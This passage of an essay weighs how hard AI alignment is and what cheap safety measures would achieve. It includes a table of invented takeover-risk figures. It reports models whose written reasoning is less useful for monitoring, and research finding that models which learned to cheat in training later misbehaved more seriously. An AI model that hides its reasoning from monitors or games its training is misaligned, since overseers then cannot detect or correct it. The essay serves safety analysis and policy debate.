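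Models may also reveal less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers are then less likely to notice when good behaviour has failed to carry over.

Training for capability can also work against alignment training. According to InternetUA, Anthropic research from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They did most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models, and they say aligning superintelligence is still unsolved.

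People can therefore be pleased with current models and still fear later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about the future.

### How hard is alignment?

Whether safety measures that take little compute or time are enough depends mostly on how hard alignment is. The table illustrates this with invented figures. It assumes that without these measures, takeover risk is 5 percent if alignment is easy, 60 percent if it is moderately hard and 95 percent if it is very hard. With them, the assumed risks fall to 1, 30 and 93 percent.

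| Chance that alignment is easy, moderately hard or very hard | Takeover risk without cheap measures | Takeover risk with them |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist: 90%, 8%, 2% | 11% | 5% |
| Undecided: 30%, 40%, 30% | 54% | 40% |
| Pessimist: 5%, 15%, 80% | 85% | 79% |

Someone who thinks that measures requiring little compute or time are enough has to believe that ordinary training mostly gives models the intended goals, that tests reveal the exceptions, and that both remain true as models get stronger. If so, a race is much less dangerous than it looks, because every developer has enough compute and time for the necessary measures. But under the optimist's assumptions in the table, the risk is still 5 percent, mainly because of the small chance that alignment is harder than expected. To get below 1 percent, the optimist would have to be almost certain that alignment is easy and that these measures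 work even better than assumed here.

Measures that take little time or compute achieve the most if alignment is moderately hard, because careful work can then determine whether it succeeds. The bumpers plan is mainly for this case, and Anthropic thinks it could remove almost all the risk that developers unknowingly give misaligned systems with human-expert ability a chance to do severe harm. Shlegeris expects less from his ten people, but still thinks they could reduce the risk substantially. In the table, measures of this kind lower the undecided person's risk by 14 percentage points, to 40 percent. These figures justify carrying out the measures and, equally, looking for a way to slow down.

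The pessimist doubts that measures that need little compute or time will matter much. If alignment requires ideas that would take researchers many years to find, better training examples and more audits might only hide the problem until models are too strong to correct. On this view, the only worthwhile aim for a developer without a lead is to help create the political will for everyone to slow down. This fits Lifland's call for many years of slowdown. Similarly, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic is doing well if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, but that things look "rather grim for everyone" if the problems are much harder than that.

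One weakness in the pessimist's conclusion is that political will may never come, or may come too late, and even a six-percentage-point reduction in the risk of takeover would be worth a great deal. But safety measures that need few resources could make a slowdown less likely if they remove the visible misbehaviour that alarms people without fixing the deeper problem.

Some work makes sense on either view. If a developer runs the bumpers process, fails repeatedly and publishes the reasons, other developers can learn from the failures and governments get evidence that the problem is serious. Ten worried employees could collect similar evidence even if their company ignored it. But a reader of Shlegeris's essay pointed out that a careless company might stop them from publishing their findings, and might also dismiss outside research.
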